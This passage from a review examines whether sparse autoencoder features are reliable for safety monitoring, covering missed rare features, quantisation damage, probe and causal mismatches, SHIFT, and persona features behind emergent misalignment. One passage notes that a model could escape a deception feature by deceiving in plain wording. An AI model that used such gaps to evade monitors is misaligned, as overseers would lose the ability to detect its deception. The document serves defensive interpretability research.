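A TopK SAE can miss a concept because too many other features scored higher on the same text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o reword passages, checked the rewrites by hand, and measured the share of features active on the original that were still active on the rewrite.

Developers usually move from a small dictionary with few active features to a large one with many. Along that path, sensitivity in GPT-2 fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features, but only from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. When the researchers varied the two settings separately, dictionary size made little difference, but raising k, the number of features the SAE keeps active, from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a developer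 who chose k to minimize reconstruction error would have made rare features less reliable.

With a larger k, the scores around the cutoff are closer together, and a slight change of wording can reorder them. Of the features nearest the cutoff, 94.1 per cent dropped out of the top 128 after a rewrite, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest above it. Rare features are affected most because they tend to sit near the cutoff. In one case, changing "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" to "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers" moved a feature from 128th, the last place kept, to 155th.

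Some of these losses may be correct behavior, since a feature for a word should stop firing when that word disappears. The researchers also averaged the activations over each passage before applying the SAE, whereas a monitor would normally read one token at a time, so its miss rate could be quite different. Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which SAEs that use more features per token had higher average sensitivity. They tested several designs and did not examine rare features separately, which may explain the difference, but the effect of k is not settled.

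The features classed as "rare" here still fired on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of activations. About three-quarters of the working features in the largest GPT-2 dictionary fired even less often, and Huang and colleagues excluded them from these averages because there was too little data on them. A feature for sabotage would very likely be among those excluded.

Their repair adds a term to the loss. When a feature is active on the original, the term penalises the SAE unless that feature's score on the rewrite is safely above the scores of features just below the cutoff. On GPT-2 passages not used to design the repair, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction hardly changed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity rose by 1.7 percentage points from an already high 0.929, and on Gemma 2 9B it fell by 0.8 points, which is within the noise.

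The repaired GPT-2 features still missed 45 per cent of rewrites. Part of the gain may come from features firing more readily on any text. On a related measure, the share of features that stayed active on a rewrite of the same passage rose from 69 to 75.5 per cent, but the share that were also active on a rewrite of a different passage rose almost as much.

### The right direction with the wrong firing rule

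An SAE feature's direction can match a concept's almost perfectly even if the feature never fires when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested for this in a small artificial model that represented 22 known concepts in eight dimensions. Bal paired each concept with the feature whose direction was most similar, then presented the concept alone 500 times and recorded whether the feature fired.

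In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features (9 per cent) never fired, although their directions had cosine similarities above 0.999 with the concepts. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 (77 per cent) never fired. The paper's abstract says these 17 passed the usual test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but its detailed results identify only one that did. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter controls, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the test, and 3 of those (17 per cent) never fired. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 again never fired. The 9 and 17 per cent figures better indicate how often a well-matched feature never fires, because the 77 per cent figure mostly reflects poor matches in the degraded SAE.

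Both failures in the well-trained SAE arose because the model had placed two concepts in opposite directions, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues also did. Suppose concept A is (1,0), concept B is (−1,0), and the SAE has one feature with direction and encoder weights (1,0). On A, the feature's strength is 1. On B, the encoder computes −1, which ReLU replaces with zero, so a monitor that relied on the feature to detect B would always miss it. Yet researchers often ignore the sign of the cosine when matching features, and by that standard the feature matches both concepts perfectly. Moving the activation in the direction opposite to the feature's would even produce B.

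An auditor who kept the sign would not have matched this feature to B. Keeping the sign would have ruled out every failure in the retrained SAEs, so those results mainly reflect a flaw in how researchers score matches. Most of the 17 failures in the first degraded SAE had a different cause, which the sign would not reveal. A feature's encoder weights are separate from its direction, so it can point the right way and still repeatedly fall outside the top k because other features activate more strongly.

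Bal also tried a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. Bal estimated each concept's direction from the difference between activations on prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven features never fired on its concept. This single case shows that the failure can happen in a real model, but not how often. The test takes little compute because it only requires running the encoder on examples of the concept, so any developer who plans to use a feature as an alarm could run it.

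### What the dictionary leaves out

The other 76 concepts had no match, even at this low bar. Rough estimates of the directions may explain some of those cases, but dictionaries do lack many concepts, and the artificial tests in the previous section showed that rare ones are the most likely to be missing. This is because adding a feature for a concept reduces the average squared error in the loss by roughly the concept's frequency multiplied by its squared strength. A concept that occurs in one activation in 10 million would have to be 100 times as strong as one that occurs in one in 1,000 to reduce the error by the same amount.

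When an SAE misses a concept, whatever part of it other features don't capture ends up in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of this error and more than 90 per cent of its size. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same passages poorly as smaller ones did, so a developer should not expect a larger SAE to fix the passages that a smaller one reconstructed worst.

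The half that a linear function cannot predict may be different in kind. Engels and colleagues tried a better method of choosing feature strengths for the same dictionary, but it reduced this half only very slightly. Using the output of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more. This suggests much of the missing content cannot be represented with that dictionary, however well the encoder chooses feature strengths.

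Developers can at least compute the autoencoder's reconstruction error on every token. Where this error is unusually large, they should give less weight to a deception feature not firing. A small error is only mildly reassuring, because a concept can strongly affect the model's output while contributing little to the size of the activation.

### When the model changes

Developers often compress a model before deploying it, for instance by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. If they trained and tested the SAE on the original model, its features may behave differently on the compressed version. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same SAE on the same text before and after quantisation and measured how closely each feature's strengths in the two runs correlated across tokens. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation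 was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, originally stored with 16 bits per weight. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Bits per weight | Survived | In between | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
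| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

A developer would have little to worry about at 8 bits, but at 7 bits nearly a fifth of the features no longer closely tracked their original behaviour, even though the model predicted text better than before. The 6-bit model also improved on the original when perplexity was measured a second way. A developer relying on ordinary performance tests would therefore not notice that the features had changed.

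Most of the affected features at 6 and 7 bits became noisier but still resembled the originals. Features that never fired strongly were the most vulnerable. At 6 bits, 5 per cent of the quarter with the lowest peak strengths survived, compared with 92 per cent of the quarter with the highest. Removing the smallest weights, another form of compression, affected mostly the same features. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods might preserve more features. The study also excluded the rarest features, those that fired on 0.1 per cent of tokens or fewer.

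Further training is harder to assess because it is meant to change what the model does. If a feature fires differently afterwards, the concept's direction may have moved, or the model may now process the text differently. Anthropic applied one SAE to several versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked overall reconstruction error and sparsity, but these checks could not show which explanation was right for any single feature.

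Bal advises developers to use each SAE only with the exact version of the model on which they validated it. A developer who wants to follow a model through training would therefore need to keep a fixed set of passages that contain the concept and use them to measure the feature's sensitivity again on every version.

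## Do the features that explain a classifier's decision show what the model computes?

A deception feature that fired every time a model deceived someone would be good for detecting deception, but it might play no part in causing it, because activations contain a lot of information that later layers never use. To explain a decision or prevent similar ones, a developer needs to know which features helped produce it.

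The answer also depends on whether the classifier is a separate probe or the model itself. A probe that flags a reply as deceptive is a classifier that researchers have attached to the model. The model didn't use the probe's output to write the reply, so the features that explain the probe's decision may be irrelevant to the model. When the model itself answers "True" or "False", it is the classifier, and the features that led to the answer are part of its computation. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse because they use the same features with the same labels.

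### What a probe reads

A linear probe multiplies an activation x by its weights w and adds a constant b. An SAE splits the same activation into a constant c, the features that fired and the reconstruction error e. Putting the two together gives

w · x + b = (w · c + b) + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · e

Each feature therefore contributes its strength multiplied by the dot product of its direction with the probe's weights. A feature's effect on the model's answer has no such simple formula, because the later layers are not linear. Researchers usually measure this effect by ablating the feature and recording the change in the answer margin, which here is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

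Here is an invented example with two features:

| Feature | Strength | w · d | Contribution to the probe | Effect on the answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose the margin starts at 1.5, so the model answers "True". Ablating A removes most of the probe's score but only lowers the margin to 1.4, so the answer stays the same. Ablating B hardly affects the probe's score but lowers the margin to −0.5, so the model answers "False". This could easily happen if A were a feature for encyclopaedic style and most of the true statements in the probe's training data came from encyclopaedias. The probe's verdict would rest mainly on A, but a developer who suppressed A would not change the model's answer.

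The last term, w · e, can be larger than all the features' contributions together. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects when the model Qwen3-8B cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected outputs. The reconstruction error accounted for 74 per cent of the probe's margin, and the SAE's reconstruction for the other 26 per cent. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its classifications when it was applied to the reconstruction but almost none when it was applied to the real activations, so in this case the features did not explain even the probe's decisions.

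Equally accurate probes can also have different explanations. Tiwari and colleagues trained several versions of another probe, which distinguished true statements from false ones, and varied only the strength of the penalty on large weights. Every version classified at least 98 per cent of its training examples correctly, but the one with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its 30 most important features with the one that had no penalty. An explanation of one of these probes may therefore not hold for the others, let alone for the model.

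### A truth probe and a model told to lie

The main experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* used a truth probe from earlier research on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights and once by the gradient, which is how much a very small change in the feature's strength would change the answer margin.

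The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. However, the model's answer is much less sensitive to the other 88 features that the probe is aligned with. For lists of 16 to 200 features, the overlap was between 11 and 14 per cent.

The researchers then ablated equal numbers of features that ranked high on both lists, features that ranked high only on the probe's list, and random features. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only features and 1 per cent for random ones. Ablating probe-only features had the larger effect on the probe's score.

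The difference is usually smaller than this. The 27 per cent figure comes from ablating 54 shared features. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment on five samples of the data with 23 features, the averages were 10.5 per cent for shared features and 5.9 per cent for probe-only ones. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones.

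The ranking by alignment also considers only w · d and ignores how strongly the feature fires. Another method selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which includes firing strength, and used no information about the model's answers. Ablating those features flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, against 12.1 per cent for 16 shared features and 6.1 per cent for the 16 most aligned with the probe. In this case, an explanation of the probe was quite a good guide to which features affected the model's answers, provided that it used contributions rather than alignment.

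One likely reason is that the model used the direction this probe had found. Removing that direction from the activations flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, almost the same share as ablating those 16 features. A probe that had found a direction the model does not use would be more like feature A, and we would learn little about the model from its largest contributors.

The ablation also didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12 per cent) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4 per cent). Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The shared features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. A developer who saw only that ablating "truth" features changed a lying model's answers could have wrongly concluded that those features control whether it lies.

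These results come from one main probe, one model and one layer. They show that a probe's explanation can differ from the model's computation, but not how often it does.

### Do attribution methods find the features that matter?

Researchers often use attribution methods to divide a classifier's score among its inputs, which can be SAE features. Three common ones work as follows:

- Gradient × input multiplies the slope of the score with respect to a feature by the feature's distance from a baseline, such as its average strength.
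- Integrated gradients does the same but averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the actual strength.
- SHAP estimates how much the score changes when a feature is added, averaged over the different orders in which features could be added.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared all three methods with direct intervention. They trained probes on SAE features from GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used the methods to explain the probes. They then strengthened 116 features slightly, one at a time, and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

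For a linear probe the three methods always agree, because each gives feature j the score wⱼ(fⱼ − f̄ⱼ), where f̄ⱼ is the feature's baseline strength. Their agreement is a fact of algebra and says nothing about GPT-2. The more informative comparison used a small neural network as the probe. The methods' rankings of features still correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.80, but they matched the measured effects on GPT-2 much less well:

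| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two values of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP and integrated gradients thus weakly indicated which features mattered to GPT-2, but did not reliably indicate whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative. In this experiment, agreement among three methods on the same features was a poor guide to what the model used, though it might reassure an auditor.

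The methods explained the probe's score, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference, so some of the mismatch comes from the difference between the probe and the model. The mismatch therefore does not show that SHAP explains the probe badly. The difference matters for safety because a developer who applies SHAP to a deception probe usually wants to learn about the model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activity had changed, scoring 0.79 where guessing scores 0.50. When they deleted the one word that expressed the sentiment, it scored 0.52. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes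 over many features, each too small to detect. They warn that if ablating a feature has no effect, researchers should not conclude that no feature is responsible.

These results all come from one layer of GPT-2 and one simple task. Larger models could behave differently, but a developer would have to test that before trusting an attribution.

### What gradients and ablation can miss

These studies treat interventions as the standard by which to judge explanations. Interventions can mislead too, and small examples show how.

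Suppose the answer margin equals the larger of two feature strengths, minus 1, and both features fire at strength 2, so the margin is 1. Ablating either feature alone leaves the margin at 1, because the other still fires at 2, while ablating both lowers it to −1. An investigator who ablated features one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Such redundancy could be common in SAEs, where several features often represent overlapping parts of a concept.

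Features can also affect a decision only in combination. If the margin is the product of two features' strengths, 2 and 3, it equals 6, and ablating either feature reduces it to zero. Each feature then appears responsible for the whole 6, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Features can also push in opposite directions, so ablating more of them can have less effect. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of shared features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at 126. The last 30 had been pushing the other way, so removing them undid much of the effect.

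Another weakness of gradients is that they measure only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a feature adds its strength to the margin, up to a maximum of 1, and it fires at a strength of 3. A small change in strength has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though ablating the feature would lower the margin by 1. Integrated gradients gives the correct answer because it averages the slope along the path from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and 1/3 × 3 = 1. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that a single gradient estimated most features' effects accurately but underestimated them in the earliest layers, and that averaging ten gradients along the path helped considerably.

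A gradient can also be large for a feature that isn't firing, because it measures what would happen if the feature's strength rose. Ablating such a feature does nothing, which probably helps explain why ablating the 16 features with the largest gradients in the truth experiment flipped only 5.4 per cent of answers.

Finally, ablation may produce an activation that the model would never produce on its own, and the answer may change because the later layers cannot handle it. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Ablating the 16 shared features removed 5.7 per cent of the activation's length, while ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe removed 13.9 per cent and flipped fewer answers. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain why the shared features flipped more answers. The random features are a weaker control than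 they look, because most of them are inactive on any given token.

### When the model itself is the classifier

Without a probe in between, researchers can ask directly whether a set of features accounts for what the model does. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs, for example after "The athlete that the managers like". They treated the SAE's features and its reconstruction errors as parts of the model, found the parts with the largest estimated effect on the choice, and replaced everything else with its average value. They scored the selected set, which they call a circuit, as follows:

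faithfulness = (performance of the circuit − performance with everything averaged) / (performance of the full model − performance with everything averaged)

Fewer than 100 parts preserved most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. This is good evidence that SAE features can isolate some of what a model computes, at least for grammar in a very small model.

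However, the circuits included reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret, and removing these errors from the activations between layers severely damaged performance. The researchers also had to keep the circuit small to explain it in words. They gave a clear and plausible account of how the model handles verbs that follow a relative clause: it detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries that information past the clause, and then favours the matching verb. But the circuit they described, which had 86 parts, had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it preserved only about a fifth of the model's performance.

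In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to safety work. Developers often monitor the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but this reasoning might not reflect how the model reaches the answer. The researchers had five models answer questions both directly and after written reasoning, and compared the features active at the answer. They then ablated the features the two cases shared and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

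An auditor who found the same features active in both runs would have learned very little about whether those features had a causal effect. When a question had above-median feature similarity between the two runs, ablation was only about 8 per cent more likely than usual to have an above-median effect.

The controls were stronger here. On average, ablating the shared features lowered the answer's probability much more than ablating the same number of random active features, or a random set chosen to remove as much of the activation. Ablating the same number of the strongest features lowered it slightly more. Features that recur in both runs may therefore be important partly because they are strong.

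### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-known practical success for this kind of explanation is SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M's activations to classify short biographies as describing professors or nurses. The probe's output is the decision that matters here, so a developer would want an explanation of the probe.

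All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by learning gender. The researchers found the 67 features with the largest effect on its decisions and looked at what each responded to. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated those. They used biographies of female professors and male nurses only to test the resulting classifier.

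The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's prediction matches the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal. The worst group is the one of these four groups on which the classifier performed worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
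| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining used the same biased biographies, so the classifier could have relearned gender from whatever information was left, but it hardly did. SHIFT thus nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, and the researchers' judgements about the features must have been largely right. They could not try this with neurons, because they found almost none of the relevant ones interpretable.

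The method has since worked on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, although less well before retraining. Ablation alone reduced gender accuracy to 51.5 per cent but left profession accuracy at only 76.0 per cent, which retraining raised to 95.0 per cent. Ablating the same number of random features had essentially no effect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the Pythia experiment with SAEs specialised for the subject matter and improved profession accuracy after ablation by 1.7 percentage points.

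The main challenge is that the task may be too easy. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that ablating only the 10 features at the model's input gave 85.6 per cent accuracy on profession. These features can respond only to individual tokens, because the model has not yet done any processing. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, without using an SAE, gave 93.7 per cent when the probe read an early layer. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deletion gave 86.5 per cent, and SHIFT with retraining did better.

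SHIFT may therefore have succeeded by doing roughly what a search for "he" and "she" would do. If so, it could fail when no list of words captures the unwanted signal. Ablating only the 45 features beyond the input raised accuracy to 84 per cent, which is a little evidence that SHIFT can do more, though accuracy for the worst group reached just 58.5 per cent. SHIFT also has an advantage these results don't measure, because a person inspecting the features might discover that gender is the problem, which they would have to know already to delete gendered words.

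Other researchers have turned SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) scores an SAE by how much of the lost accuracy ablation restores:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

The original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. But the version in *SAEBench* selects features with a probe trained to detect gender, so it no longer tests whether a person can find a problem nobody had labelled. The score is also unreliable. On artificial data, Chanin found that a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, the score fell during training for two of four SAEs at the standard setting. These problems do not undermine the original experiment, but a good benchmark score adds little to the evidence for SHIFT.

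Stereotypes can be studied in the model itself, with no added classifier to explain. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller ablated bias features in Gemma-2-9B. When they chose the features by attribution, the model relied less on race and gender stereotypes about professions but could still recognise demographic groups from names. This suggests that ablating features can reduce a harmful use of information without removing the information itself.

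A safety application would need a harder separation. A model that tries to do what people want and one that tries to look as if it does could receive identical rewards in training, just as gender and profession were indistinguishable in the biased biographies. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT with this problem in mind. But no list of words separates the two aims, so SHIFT's success on nurses and professors is weak evidence that it would separate a model with one aim from a model with the other.

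### Reasoning, or its vocabulary?

SHIFT depends on people understanding what the features represent. That is fairly easy for gender, which often appears in single words, but much harder for something like reasoning. Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing activations on worked solutions and ordinary text, then choosing the features whose activations differ most. But worked solutions also use words such as "wait" and "therefore" much more often, so this method could find features for those words rather than for reasoning.

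In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect this. They assume that an activation represents a word-like cue in one direction and the content of the reasoning across many others. If the SAE's directions are at right angles to each other, a sparsity penalty with weight λ lowers each feature's strength by λ/2, or to zero if the activation's component in that feature's direction is smaller than λ/2.

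Suppose the cue has size 2 in a single direction, and the reasoning has the same total size spread equally over 16 directions. Each of the 16 directions then has size 0.5, since √(16 × 0.5²) = 2. With λ = 1, the SAE represents the cue at strength 1.5 and the reasoning at zero in all 16 directions, although both were equally large in the activation. Real SAEs learn their directions and could represent the reasoning more efficiently, so the researchers present this as a reason to run tests, not as a proof about real models.

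They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text, and checked whether the feature became more active. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active.

The range includes features that reacted quite weakly, and the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest result. Across the 14 combinations involving their main models, 23 to 66 per cent of the features reacted strongly. A feature that responds to "therefore" could also respond to reasoning, so these results alone do not show that the features track only vocabulary.

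For features that did not react, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but made a feature fire at more than half its maximum strength, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature almost stopped firing. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic style. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

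This standard is demanding, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and almost any detector will fail on some texts designed to defeat it. The search shows that exceptions exist but does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use, so some of these features might still be useful as imperfect detectors. The researchers also acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning across many features, which their tests of single features would miss. Their results do show that, for the features they tested, a difference between two sets of texts does not prove that a feature represents reasoning.

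Safety teams often choose features in much the same way, as Anthropic did for deception and evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. To check whether a deception feature responds only to vocabulary, a developer could insert words like "secretly" into harmless text and rewrite deceptive text in the bland language of an expense report. If the feature fires on the harmless text but not on the deceptive text, a model could avoid detection by deceiving people in ordinary words.

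## Does changing a feature change the behaviour it is named for?

A feature's label describes the text on which the feature fires, but the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction. Strengthening a "refusal" feature therefore won't necessarily make the model refuse more often, and suppressing a "deception" feature won't necessarily make it deceive less.

### What an intervention can show

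If researchers strengthen a feature, changing nothing else, and the model refuses more often, they have found one cause of refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) say that a feature "mediates" a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour. They add that the feature need not have a single meaning, and that other features may mediate the same behaviour.

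The label could still be wrong. A feature labelled "refusal" might represent a stern tone, and a model that adopts a stern tone might refuse more. The result also holds only for the strengths the researchers tried. Templeton and colleagues found with Claude that such strengths often lie outside the range the feature reaches on its own.

Adding any large vector to an activation disturbs the model, which makes it hard to be sure that nothing else has changed. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random features at a similar strength, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also check that the model still writes fluently and keeps unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. Without these checks, a developer could mistake a general loss of competence for better behaviour, for example if the model stopped deceiving people only because it could no longer write coherently.

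### Persona features

Some of the best evidence that features can control a safety-relevant behaviour comes from OpenAI. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then looked for features that could explain it.

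The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to the finished model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after the fine-tuning, using 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

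The strongest of the ten features activates on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The other nine also had both effects. The suppression result is more convincing because the researchers had picked these features for their power to induce misalignment, which did not guarantee that subtracting them would reduce it in the fine-tuned models.

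The change in the toxic persona feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fine-tuning subjects examined. The feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, but the models still scored zero for misalignment at that level. The tests detected misalignment only when 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad.

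The researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for when they chose the feature, which weakens this apparent early warning. They partly addressed this by ranking features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have to work out which of the 100 mattered. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because the misbehaviour was easy to elicit and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, which made its effects stand out.

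In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models and added a control with random features. They picked 126 features from those that fine-tuning had shifted most, choosing ones whose labels suggested traits such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Steering with 25 of these (20 per cent) made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

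For comparison, they steered each model with 50 random features from the same heavily shifted group. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features produced an average of at most 0.2 per cent misaligned answers at their best steering strength, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen features. The labels were therefore informative, but four out of five features with a suitable label failed to steer the model. How much a feature had shifted during fine-tuning did not predict whether it would steer the model, so audits like that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which begin with the features that rose most, should not treat a feature's rank as a measure of its influence.

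### The cost of stronger refusals

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They noted which features were active while the model refused one dangerous request, tested which of these increased refusals more widely, and held the best one at a fixed strength of 10 or 12. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

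| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At strength 10, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 32 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by 35. The feature controls refusal, but strengthening it did not make the model better at telling which requests to refuse.

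Refusals don't explain the lower test scores, because the researchers found none among those answers. The model was wrong more often, and on MMLU it chose option C much more than any other. To test whether the refusal feature was the cause, they strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy could fall even further, and one answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this kind of steering in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60 to 80 per cent and lowered the GSM8K score from 79 to 61 per cent.

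Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced these side effects in *REINS*. They argue that strengthening refusal has too little effect while features that support the harmful answer remain active. Their method selects those features separately for each prompt and sets them to zero. It also strengthens refusal features at the start of the reply. An optional gate applies the steering only when the features active on a prompt resemble those active on harmful prompts. They tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with harmful requests that this model usually answered, which is why the unsteered rate is so high. "Collapsed" means the output was degenerate text, and the last column measures unintended changes to other outputs.

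| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals | Collapsed | MMLU-Pro | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| Refusal features only | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| REINS with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

The third row, an adaptation of O'Brien and colleagues' method, shows why researchers need to check fluency. Harmful answers fell by 25 points, but refusals did not rise, and most of the apparent gain in safety came from broken text. REINS produced real refusals, and the gate removed nearly all of the side effects. However, the method depends on how well the gate recognises harmful prompts, and more than a quarter of the answers were still harmful.

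### Compared with simply asking

The rival methods in that table all steer with SAE features. A developer would also want to know whether features are better than an instruction in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this by trying to make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer they studied. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

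score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer scores zero overall if any of its ratings is zero. For example, a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if the user asked for a soup recipe and did not get one.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
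| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

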